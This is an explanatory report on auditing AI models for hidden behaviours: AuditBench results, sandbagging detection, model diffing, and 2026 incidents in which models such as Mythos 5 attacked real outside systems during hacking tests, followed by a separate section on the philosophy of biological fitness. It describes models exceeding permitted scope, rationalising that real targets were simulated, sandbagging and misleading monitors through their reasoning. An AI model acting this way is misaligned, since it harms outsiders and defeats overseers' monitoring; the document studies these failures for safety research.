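Tools that use a model's internals helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker concealment training. The five tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. With the stronger concealment training, they made the agent slightly worse on average. Activation oracles and one form of steering helped most, while sparse autoencoders added little.

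Success rates differed widely between behaviours, which averages over the 56 models do not show. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two black-box tools. No internal tool helped with models that flattered Anthropic researchers. But when the agent had such a model write the user's side of conversations, many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. Following this clue, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker concealment training.

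### Why good evidence often didn't help the agent

Some tools produced relevant evidence about a model, yet the agent did no better with them. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. They found it by also testing the tools without the agent. In one of these tests, an AI judge that knew the planted behaviour decided whether a tool's output pointed to it.

The gap arose partly because the agent used good tools too little. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask the model to continue plain text, it never did. It also used some tools badly. When it could choose how an answer began, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

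Other tools distracted the agent. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. After reading Petri's transcripts, the agent questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of the runs with transcripts, it used these questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to most of the planted behaviours.

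The hardest part was turning evidence into the right guess. One model hard-coded the expected test answers when a programming problem was impossible. The sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This is an obvious clue to someone who knows the planted behaviour, but the agent responded with general questions about coding and puzzles. The agent also misread behavioural evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

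Many studies of interpretability tools show that a method's output matches a property the researchers already know about. The gap suggests that such results are weak evidence that the tool will help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. The gap also makes AuditBench's ranking somewhat provisional. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind today's best models, and a better agent might get more out of an activation oracle, although it would probably write better test prompts too.

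### Later methods on the same models

Several groups tested new methods on AuditBench in 2026. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made nearly 600 variants of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with known planted behaviours. They then trained one *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, that made each variant describe its behaviour when asked. They could attach the same adapter to a new variant and question it. An agent with the adapter succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that used internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

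Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on models from the two earlier games. On an open copy of the hidden-objective model, it brought out 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it, but the model's answers never mentioned aiming for high scores from reward models. On the AI Security Institute's sandbaggers, 33.0% of the answers mentioned some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. By Bayes' rule, one such answer roughly doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. This is far from proof, but it is useful because the blue team had struggled to find any reliable sign.

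One experiment by Shenoy and colleagues bears on whether planted properties are realistic. The adapter is normally used to find behaviours added to the starting model it was trained on. For two AuditBench behaviours, they also tested it when the behaviour was already in the starting model during the adapter's training. The adapter still revealed the behaviours, but the share of answers that did so fell from 22% to 8% for one and from 26% to 10% for the other. Auditors of a new model would often face this harder case, because they may have no earlier version that they know to be safe.

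A paper at the ICML 2026 conference, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, compares an altered model with the original. Its white-box method starts from the change in each matrix of weights and splits it into components, ordered by strength:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is the strength of a component, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the directions it connects. The method keeps only the strongest component, adds it to the original weights, and asks the resulting model about its unusual habits. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, an earlier write-up of this method, suggests that the strongest component might hold the planted behaviour while the weaker ones hold the effects of the concealment training. If so, removing the weaker components would leave a model that has the behaviour but no longer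 hides it. The write-up acknowledges that this is speculative.

The method succeeded on 85% to 98% of models trained on documents, but only on 18% to 38% of those trained on conversations. GPT-5 made the guesses, so these figures aren't directly comparable with AuditBench's. In the write-up's test on the hidden-objective model, which has many habits, the strongest component alone revealed nothing. With the strongest three components, GPT-5 identified three of the biases and tentatively guessed that reward models were involved.

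The ICML paper's other method looks for words to which the altered model gives a higher probability than a reference model does, including words too improbable to appear in normal answers. It did about as well as the white-box method, and it can work without the original model by using a reference model with a safety prompt. The paper calls it black-box, but it needs the probabilities of possible next words, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. The white-box method ends with an interview. Both methods show that comparing a model with an earlier one can be very informative, but they don't show that internal evidence is better than behavioural evidence.

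Natural language autoencoders have had only a limited trial on AuditBench. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* had an AI judge guess each model's behaviour from a selection of descriptions. With one way of choosing the descriptions, the judge guessed correctly 40% of the time for models without concealment training, 31% after the weaker kind and 0% after the stronger kind. Even after the stronger training, a judge that knew the behaviour could find some evidence of it in the descriptions. The test had few runs, and no agent followed up the clues, although such back-and-forth had helped agents in the hidden-objective game. Training the autoencoders for longer may not solve the problem, because Bazzani and Mossing found that they improved at all the auditing tasks early in training but got worse at some of them after long training.

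### Why the results disagree

Internal methods looked better than black-box methods in the sandbagging game and worse in AuditBench, probably mainly because the auditors were looking for different kinds of property. AuditBench's behaviours are things a model does, so one clear example can reveal them once the agent finds the right input. A sandbagging model produces wrong answers, and if it imitates a weaker model well, its answers look just like the weaker model's. Reading more of them won't help much, so the blue team had to look inside the model or change it.

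The blue team's success also depended on the red team's effort. In a trial game with simpler sandbaggers and no distracting habits in the harmless models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and raised no false alarms.

AuditBench shows how much an auditing agent's success depends on how researchers plant a property. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and given the stronger kind. On the second group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of its own behaviour can repeat them, which is probably why asking it to continue plain text worked so well. The hidden-objective model was also trained on text about its biases. Nobody knows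 which kind of training best resembles how a dangerous property would arise by accident, so a tool that works only on models trained on documents may have little use in practice.

The searchers also differed, and each result reflects both the tool and whoever used it. Three of four human teams found the hidden objective, while a single AI agent found it in 13% of runs. But people can also misuse good evidence, as the blue team did when it set aside the probes that pointed to Cedar.

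The rules for success also differed. AuditBench's agent knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, and it could make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. The blue team didn't know how many models were sandbagging and lost points for suspecting harmless ones. A tool that produces many plausible suspicions therefore does well under AuditBench's rules but badly under the blue team's. Auditing a real model is closer to the blue team's task, because the model may have no hidden behaviour and a company will want to know which of ten suspicions is true before it delays a release.

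## Evidence from released models and real incidents

Developers sometimes examine a model's internals before releasing it and publish some of their findings in a *system card*, a document that describes the model's tests and known problems. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model often recognised safety tests as tests (evaluation awareness) and tended to behave unusually well when it did. To address this, researchers found internal representations connected with being tested and repeated some tests while suppressing those representations. Misbehaviour became more common in some of these runs, which suggests that the ordinary results were too favourable. Anthropic still judged the model better aligned than its predecessors and released it.

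The evidence in that experiment was still a count of bad actions, and an increase in that count is convincing only if steering in a random direction doesn't also cause it.

A short review before release can also miss problems that take time to appear. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using Claude Mythos Preview widely as an internal agent. But the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

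### Attacks on real systems during tests

Between July and September 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had attacked real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. These tests are usually *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a mock network and retrieve secret data. Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) describes four incidents involving different Claude models. The models were told that they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

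Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in a July test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI counted 19 cases in 122 attempts by all the agents on two challenges, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

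People found these incidents in records of what the models had done. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and a fourth in transcripts this search had missed.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real. Recording the model's activations during the usual tests could also have missed the problem.

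Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on tasks designed to teach it to respect boundaries. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests before release, which was a hint of a problem, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers it a mistake to have removed those tasks from training.

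### Telling the model that its target was real

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the attacks mainly as operational failures. The models had written that their targets were part of a simulation, and the company took them to believe it. By September, it had come to think it had relied too heavily on the models' own accounts.

One reason was an experiment in which researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the PyPI incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognised new evidence as real in its written reasoning in only about 1% of actions. It could evidently interpret such evidence correctly, but did so far less often during the task.

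At AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack on the maintainer in a simulator. During long tasks, a model's history is periodically replaced by a summary, and they edited the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code. They added up to 16 statements suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 replays. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.)

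The edits changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. When the researchers asked directly, it took about four edits on average for most of its answers to state that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in circumstances where they answered that attacking would harm real people, so a tester who only asked questions would have been reassured. The result depended on the exact question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

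Anthropic got a more encouraging result with a similar method. After it added a line to the latest tool output, unambiguously identifying the target as a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

The position of the warning may partly explain the difference. In another experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. AISI's edits were in a summary of earlier work, and the model then had up to 50 turns to act.

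All these experiments produced behavioural evidence. The researchers learned much more from them than from the original tests because they now knew which details to vary. The experiments also needed access that most outsiders lack, including the models' full written reasoning and permission to run the models without cyber safeguards.

### What the activations added

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders and the *template lens* to look for differences between what Mythos 5 wrote and what it represented internally. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, it detected words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model had called the environment simulated, the autoencoders'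 descriptions suggested that it was real.

Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, which seems right. Signs of doubt were only about 1.4 times as common as in the control. The 44 descriptions are harder to weigh, because Lek and colleagues found many false claims in such descriptions. The word "real" is also ambiguous, since one description said that a real payment page had loaded, which might only mean that the page worked. It would help to know how often the same descriptions appear when the internet really is simulated.

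The autoencoders also consistently produced descriptions of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply summarise the text, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Anthropic made a more useful comparison using an unreleased research model that had broken into another organisation's system. It asked this model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it wouldn't, but in 210 of these it continued anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Anthropic found stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 answers, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped.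 If that second group was just the other 15 answers, the comparison is weak, because 15 answers would contain no signs about half the time even if the signs were equally common in both groups.

The activations therefore added little to the main finding, that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in a biased way. They did provide some evidence about whether the model had doubts it didn't express, which is hard to determine from behaviour. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. So even a company with full access to the weights relied mainly on behavioural evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues also relied heavily on written reasoning and answers, and acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either, because both come from the model under investigation.

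Written reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as a researcher. Anthropic gave the PyPI transcript to an AI monitor designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But reasoning can also help a monitor. The monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if the model had not written about the harm it was causing.

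The probes in Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which normally stop users from hacking with Claude, flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three incidents the company studied closely. Many of those turns came before the models had reached the public internet, so the probes seem to detect hacking in general. They would help block attacks by ordinary users, but an evaluator couldn't use them to tell whether a model had gone beyond a permitted exercise.

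### Whether newer models behave better

Both organisations then built broader tests, using simulated exercises designed to elicit attacks on outsiders. AISI used 100 scenarios and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic recorded whether a model took any severely harmful action, including faking an identity or deceiving a person.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: took a severely harmful action |
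|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the worst in both tests, but the newer models' rates differ greatly between the two. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, and models could solve its exercises only by going out of scope. Its automated tester also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the company warns that the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. The figures are useful for comparing models within one test, but not for estimating how often a model would attack someone in ordinary use.

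The improvement since Mythos 5 could mean that the newer models are better aligned or that they are better at recognising alignment tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, while newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is due to better test recognition. Suppressing the newer models' internal representations of being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, could help to find out. If attacks stayed rare, better alignment would become the more likely explanation.

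Such an experiment would have to distinguish a model's belief that it is in an alignment test, which gives it a reason to behave well, from a belief that it is in a simulation, which may lead it to conclude that attacking is harmless. In Anthropic's replication, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only in runs where its reasoning treated the whole environment or the people in it as fake. Suppressing a general representation of being tested could therefore make misbehaviour more or less common, depending on which belief it weakened. This may be one reason studies of evaluation awareness have found effects in different directions.

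If a model recognises every test, behavioural results can't rule out that it behaves well only because it is being tested. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 didn't try to deliver malicious code in any of AISI's 300 runs. By the rule of three, this gives an upper bound of 1% on the rate, or 3% if the three runs of each scenario always turn out alike. But the bound applies only where the model is as likely to suspect a test as it was in these runs.

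AISI's findings on OpenAI's models also show how much a model's measured behaviour depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. In OpenAI's own test of overreach, GPT-6 Astra had scored zero, far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests differ in many ways, and in 89% of AISI's runs GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated, so it might act differently on real systems. Still, the attacks were out of scope even within the simulation, and nothing in GPT-6 Astra's score on OpenAI's test indicated that it would attempt them.

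Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that this happened in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. They therefore recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when a model describes its environment as simulated.

Other developers' disclosures about the 2026 incidents also mainly describe what their models did. OpenAI published a technical report about an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, along with notices about other incidents and nine further reports of misalignment. Meta disclosed an incident in an outside company's test, and Google said one of its models had entered three outside systems without authorisation.

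### Evidence that decision-makers can act on

Suspicious internal evidence is harder to act on than an attack on a real system, where people at least know that something went wrong. For example, a deception probe might give a suspicious reading when a model is asked about its safety research, even though nobody can find a fault in the research itself. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, argues that such evidence is unlikely to persuade enough people to take a costly step, such as withdrawing the model. Greenblatt thinks this would be true even if the internal method had strong theoretical and experimental support. Convincing evidence would have to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand, and even that might not be enough.

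This argument is about persuasion, since an evaluator could have excellent internal evidence that a model is dangerous and still fail to convince the people who decide. Greenblatt sees other uses for such evidence. It could lead researchers to an input that makes the model do something obviously bad, although a determined enough search might make any model look bad. Employees who found the evidence convincing could take inexpensive precautions. Researchers could also use a reliable detector to learn which training methods remove misalignment. One reader objected that a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it, and Greenblatt agrees that the detector's value depends on how robust it is.

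Internal evidence might also help people interpret bad behaviour they have already seen. Anthropic used it this way when it asked whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed that its targets were simulated, and gave the evidence the modest weight that Greenblatt would expect. This supports the argument only weakly, because the activation results were ambiguous. A method that had repeatedly exposed planted properties with few false alarms might deserve more trust. Greenblatt accepts that internal evidence could be enough if it also predicted the model's behaviour.

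Companies could make it easier to act on internal evidence by deciding in advance what result would delay a release. Greenblatt suggests well-enforced commitments of this kind, perhaps even legally binding contracts between people who are more worried about misalignment and people who are less worried. Sceptics would then agree to the test before knowing whether its result would be inconvenient.

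### Requiring developers to understand their models

Hubinger (2023), in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, worries that if behavioural tests become the accepted standard of safety, a company whose model passes will have little reason to look for deception that the tests can't detect. Hubinger thinks behavioural tests work better for capabilities. Developers can usually bring out a hidden ability by training the model on the task, because weak answers score badly. But a deceptive model that acts aligned already scores well, so training doesn't push it to reveal its deception.

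Hubinger therefore proposes evaluating whether a developer understands what kind of model it has produced and why. The requirements would become stricter as models became more capable. Developers could show this understanding through interpretability or through a good account of how their training shapes a model. Hubinger would keep behavioural tests, partly because they could find the first clear example of a deceptive model, which researchers could then study.

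The proposal's main difficulty is that nobody knows how to test this kind of understanding. *Causal scrubbing* checks an explanation by replacing the parts of a computation that are irrelevant according to that explanation, but a developer could pass by claiming that every part of the model matters. Auditing games test tools rather than a developer's understanding of a particular model. Another test would be to have a developer predict how its model will behave on new inputs, but the developer might do this by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either. Correct predictions on inputs that are safe to test also wouldn't guarantee correct predictions on dangerous ones.

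In a later comment, Hubinger suggests a weaker standard that would require developers to explain each failure after it happened. Anthropic couldn't fully meet even this standard for Mythos 5. It searched its training records for the origin of the model's biased reasoning but found no single cause. Mild forms of it appeared in about 2% to 3% of training episodes and didn't become more common as training went on.

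Anthropic found that more training in respecting boundaries helps. It gave this training to a copy of the model from midway through the original training. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Anthropic learned something useful for training the next model by changing the training and measuring behaviour, without an account of the mechanism inside the network.

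Greenblatt and Hubinger disagree less than they may seem to. Greenblatt predicts what people will find convincing, while Hubinger wants rules that would restrict a model even if nobody has caught it misbehaving. Such a rule could be the kind of advance commitment Greenblatt thinks might work, but only if people can agree on a test of understanding.

### What laws presume and what auditors can check

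Current laws mostly require tests, documents and reports from developers. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Companies can meet many of these requirements with behavioural evidence and their own documentation.

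*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that such evidence can't support some of the claims that companies are now expected to make under laws and official guidelines. The paper examines 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, comparing the access that each one's accepted evidence seems to require with the access that independent evaluators normally get. It calls the difference the *audit gap*. It gives SB 53 its worst rating because the law addresses catastrophic risks, but independent evaluators don't routinely have the access needed to check claims about them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party safety determinations, but the governor vetoed it.

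They consider behavioural evidence sufficient for showing that a model has a capability or for measuring bias and robustness, but not for showing that it has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive, because a model could hide these things during tests. They think those last two claims require evidence about mechanisms, though they accept that current methods can't provide enough of it.

The authors work at Lexsi Labs, an interpretability company that could benefit if regulators asked for more internal evidence. Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probes, but most of the probes' alarms would be false if deception were rare. They also cite the game in which human teams looked for a hidden objective, and say interpretability tools gave the winning teams their advantage over the team that failed. As they note, the team that failed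 had no access to the training data, so the tools may not explain the difference.

The size of the gap depends partly on how one reads the law. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output. Seth and Sankarapu object that the Act sets no standard for how faithful an explanation must be to the system's workings. But a doctor who knows how often patients with a given risk score become ill may be able to interpret that score correctly without knowing how the network computed it. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish complying with a law from verifying a safety claim, and their strongest point is that a company can comply fully and still give the public little evidence about hidden aims.

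Their remedy is fairly modest. They want legal texts to limit the weight given to behavioural evidence, and developers to extend the access they already voluntarily give evaluators before release. Evaluators could then use linear probes, activation patching and comparisons of a model before and after training. These comparisons had mixed success in the experiments with planted properties.

Voluntary access is a fragile basis for either kind of evidence. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). AISI included the model in its later investigation and could read the model's full reasoning, but it lacked the training information it needed to test its explanation of the attacks. For its own incidents, Anthropic has agreed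 to let METR examine a wide range of transcripts and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to any extension.

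## What an organism's traits reveal about its fitness

Biologists can often show that a trait, such as a deep beak, helps animals survive in a particular place and year. They can rarely work out an organism's overall fitness from its traits, because it has a great many of them and their effects depend on where it lives. Ngo therefore had good reason to doubt in 2018 that anyone could write a simple equation for fitness. What traits reveal also depends on the meaning of "fitness", which biologists and philosophers use in at least three ways.

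### A count, a propensity and good design

Fitness can be defined as the number of offspring an organism actually leaves, or the average number for organisms of the same type. Biologists like this definition because it makes fitness measurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* quotes the biologist C. H. Waddington, who wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation".

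Many philosophers instead define fitness as a *propensity*, a tendency to leave offspring that an organism has even if luck intervenes. A fair coin has an even chance of landing heads even if it lands tails three times in a row. Similarly, an organism can be likely to leave many offspring and die without any. The usual measure of this propensity is the expected number of offspring,

$$W = \sum_i i\,p_i$$

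where $p_i$ is the probability of having exactly $i$ offspring. Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, gives the example of an organism with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 of having 0, 1, 2 and 3 offspring. Its expected number is 0.875, which is roughly the average it would have if it could live its life again and again in identical circumstances. This measure combines survival with fertility. If an egg has a probability $p$ of becoming an adult, and an adult has $e$ expected offspring, the fitness is $pe$. A trait that makes an animal very sturdy but sterile therefore has a fitness of zero.

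Fitness can also mean how well an organism's traits suit its environment, which philosophers call *ecological fitness*. Sober recounts that this is close to the word's original meaning in biology. In that sense, avoiding predators and building a good nest contributed to fitness, while the peacock's tail seemed to be a separate topic.

In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven described a case that separates the offspring count from the other two meanings of fitness. Identical twins live in the same environment. One dies in an accident before breeding, and the other has offspring. The twins have different counts, but they seem equally well designed and equally likely to reproduce.

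Sober (2019), in *Fitness and the Twins*, isn't convinced that the twins have the same propensity. If lightning killed the first twin on top of a mountain while the other was at the bottom, their chances of being struck were different. Even if they were standing side by side, the small difference in position might have mattered. Someone has to decide which differences count as differences in environment, and Sober thinks evolutionary theory doesn't settle this.

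### The circularity problem

Darwin's theory says that some kinds of organism become more common because they are fitter. If "fitter" only means that they left more offspring, this explanation is circular. The number of offspring can be a good measure of reproductive success, but it doesn't explain why those organisms succeeded. Critics have long used this point to argue that the theory is empty.

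The propensity view avoids the circle by separating an organism's tendency to leave offspring from the number it actually leaves. A fitter organism will probably leave more offspring, but it may not, just as a coin biased towards heads may land tails. Cooper (1988), in *Fitness and Explanation*, points out that this leaves the theory's central principle with hardly any biological content, since the principle is only that an organism with a higher expected number of offspring than another will probably have more. Defenders of the propensity view accept this and find the biological content in particular applications, such as the claim that light-coloured moths on dark trees survive less often because birds can see them.

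Critics reply that a propensity explains very little. *Fitness as a Function* argues that a propensity to dissolve hardly explains why something dissolves, and at best points to an explanation. Cooper makes a similar point about a rare variety that is likely to spread through a population but dies out instead. It is hard to see how its tendency to spread explains that outcome. If the variety does spread, the factors that made it likely to, such as better camouflage, explain its success. Learning that a variety spread because of a real advantage and not by luck is still informative, but a biologist would then want to know what the advantage was.

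The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould gave a different answer when the writer Tom Bethell revived the charge of circularity in the 1970s. Gould argued that some traits are better designs for an environment by an engineer's standards, whether or not the organisms that have them survive. The climate grew colder before the woolly mammoth evolved its shaggy coat, so an engineer who knew about the cold could have predicted that thicker hair would help.

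On this view, the claim that better-designed organisms tend to survive is testable, and some of Darwin's rivals denied it. The American palaeontologist Alpheus Hyatt thought that lineages grow old as individuals do, and that in their old age the best-designed members die out and deformed ones remain. Others believed that the Irish elk became extinct because its antlers could not stop growing larger over the generations. These theories could have been right, and Gould argued that they failed because the evidence went against them.

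Engineering standards are difficult to apply to a whole organism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how many "design problems" an environment sets, and how anyone could measure how much better one organism solves them than another. A thick coat helps in the cold but may be a burden in summer, and no engineering principle determines how to weigh the benefit against the burden. The obvious way to weigh them is to ask which animal will leave more descendants, but that brings back the original difficulty. Gould's answer therefore works best for single traits whose function is obvious.

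Even so, biologists sometimes need evidence about design. Suppose they estimate that two varieties should leave offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3, but in the next generation the ratio is 5 to 5. The estimate may have been wrong, or the cause may be *drift*, the effect of chance on which organisms happen to reproduce. Counts from earlier generations won't completely settle which explanation is right, since chance may have affected them too. The encyclopedia concludes that biologists need a way to learn about fitness differences that doesn't depend on past counts. That seems slightly too strong, because in a large population over many generations, chance becomes a poor explanation for a persistent difference. In a small population, however, knowing that one variety is much better camouflaged could show which explanation is right.

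### Why the expected number of offspring isn't enough

The expected number of offspring can be a poor guide to which organisms will have descendants. Sober describes a population of 10 animals that each year has an even chance of tripling or dying out. After three years, it has a 1 in 8 chance of having grown to 270 animals and a 7 in 8 chance of having died out. Its expected size is 33.75, more than three times the original, even though extinction is much more likely than growth.

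Variation from year to year causes a similar problem. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which one organism has 2 offspring every year while another has 1 and 3 in alternate years. Both average 2. If their descendants keep to the same patterns, after ten generations the first line has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ members and the second has $3^5 = 243$. (The encyclopedia gives 512 for the first, which is the figure after nine generations.)

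Sometimes we have to count an organism's grandchildren as well as its offspring to judge its fitness. Suppose a population has two females for every male. Since every animal has one mother and one father, the average son will have twice as many offspring as the average daughter, say 6 compared with 3. A mother with ten daughters can then expect 30 grandchildren, while one with five daughters and five sons can expect 45, even though both have ten offspring. The statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher used this reasoning to explain why sex ratios tend to be even.

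To cover all such cases, the philosophers Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey define fitness over an unlimited future:

$$F = \exp\left(\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \phi(t)\right]\right)$$

Here $\phi(t)$ is the number of descendants at time $t$, and the average is over all the ways the family line could develop. An organism whose line always has exactly one offspring per generation has a fitness of 1. If each member of the line has an even chance of 0 or 2 offspring, the line will almost certainly die out, so its fitness is lower even though the expected number of offspring is the same. The definition handles many of the awkward cases, but Sober objects that it requires information about distant descendants that biologists almost never have.

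Another complication is that fitness can depend on something outside the organism that has no effect on it. The biologist John Gillespie showed that when animals of the same type vary by chance in how many offspring they have, a trait's fitness is approximately

$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

where $\mu$ is the average number of offspring, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $N$ the size of the whole population. A bird that lays ten eggs in one nest, with a 10% chance that predators miss it, has a 90% chance of losing everything. If it builds two nests with five eggs each, the expected number of surviving offspring is still 1, but the chance of losing everything falls to 81%. The second strategy is fitter, and its advantage is larger in a small population. Sober concludes that fitness in this sense isn't a propensity of the organism alone, since no examination of the bird would reveal how many other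 birds there are.

### A cockroach and a zebra

A cockroach and a zebra could be equally fit, the cockroach because it can hide in cracks and the zebra because it is fast. Philosophers say that fitness *supervenes* on physical properties, which means that two organisms can't differ in fitness unless they also differ in some other property or in their environment. The reverse doesn't hold, because organisms that differ in every obvious respect can have the same fitness.

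The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg concluded that no manageable general laws lead from physical traits to fitness. As Cooper explains, Rosenberg also used this against the propensity view. If the cockroach's tendency to reproduce and the zebra's share no physical basis, it isn't clear what calling them the same tendency adds.

Sober replied that useful laws can exist at a more abstract level. Fisher's argument about sons and daughters applies to any species in which each offspring has a mother and a father and certain other conditions hold, whether its members have legs, wings or leaves. It therefore explains something that a list of physical causes for each species would miss. Weber (1996) is also less pessimistic, arguing in *Fitness Made Physical* that fitness depends causally on an organism's physical properties, so biologists can explain it causally, at least in particular cases.

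This disagreement is partly about how general an explanation has to be. A biologist can learn which traits help zebras escape from lions without expecting the answer to apply to cockroaches.

### Judging a coin without tossing it

You can find out whether a coin is fair by tossing it many times, or by examining the coin and how someone tosses it. Sober thinks that the second method almost never works for an individual organism, because its fitness depends on far more factors. The first doesn't work either, because an organism lives only once. Estimating its fitness from the number of offspring it had would be like estimating a coin's bias from a single toss. Biologists can sometimes judge an individual's fitness, for instance if they know that an animal has a genetic defect that will kill it before it can breed. They could also estimate fitness from a large number of clones raised in identical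 conditions, but they seldom have these.

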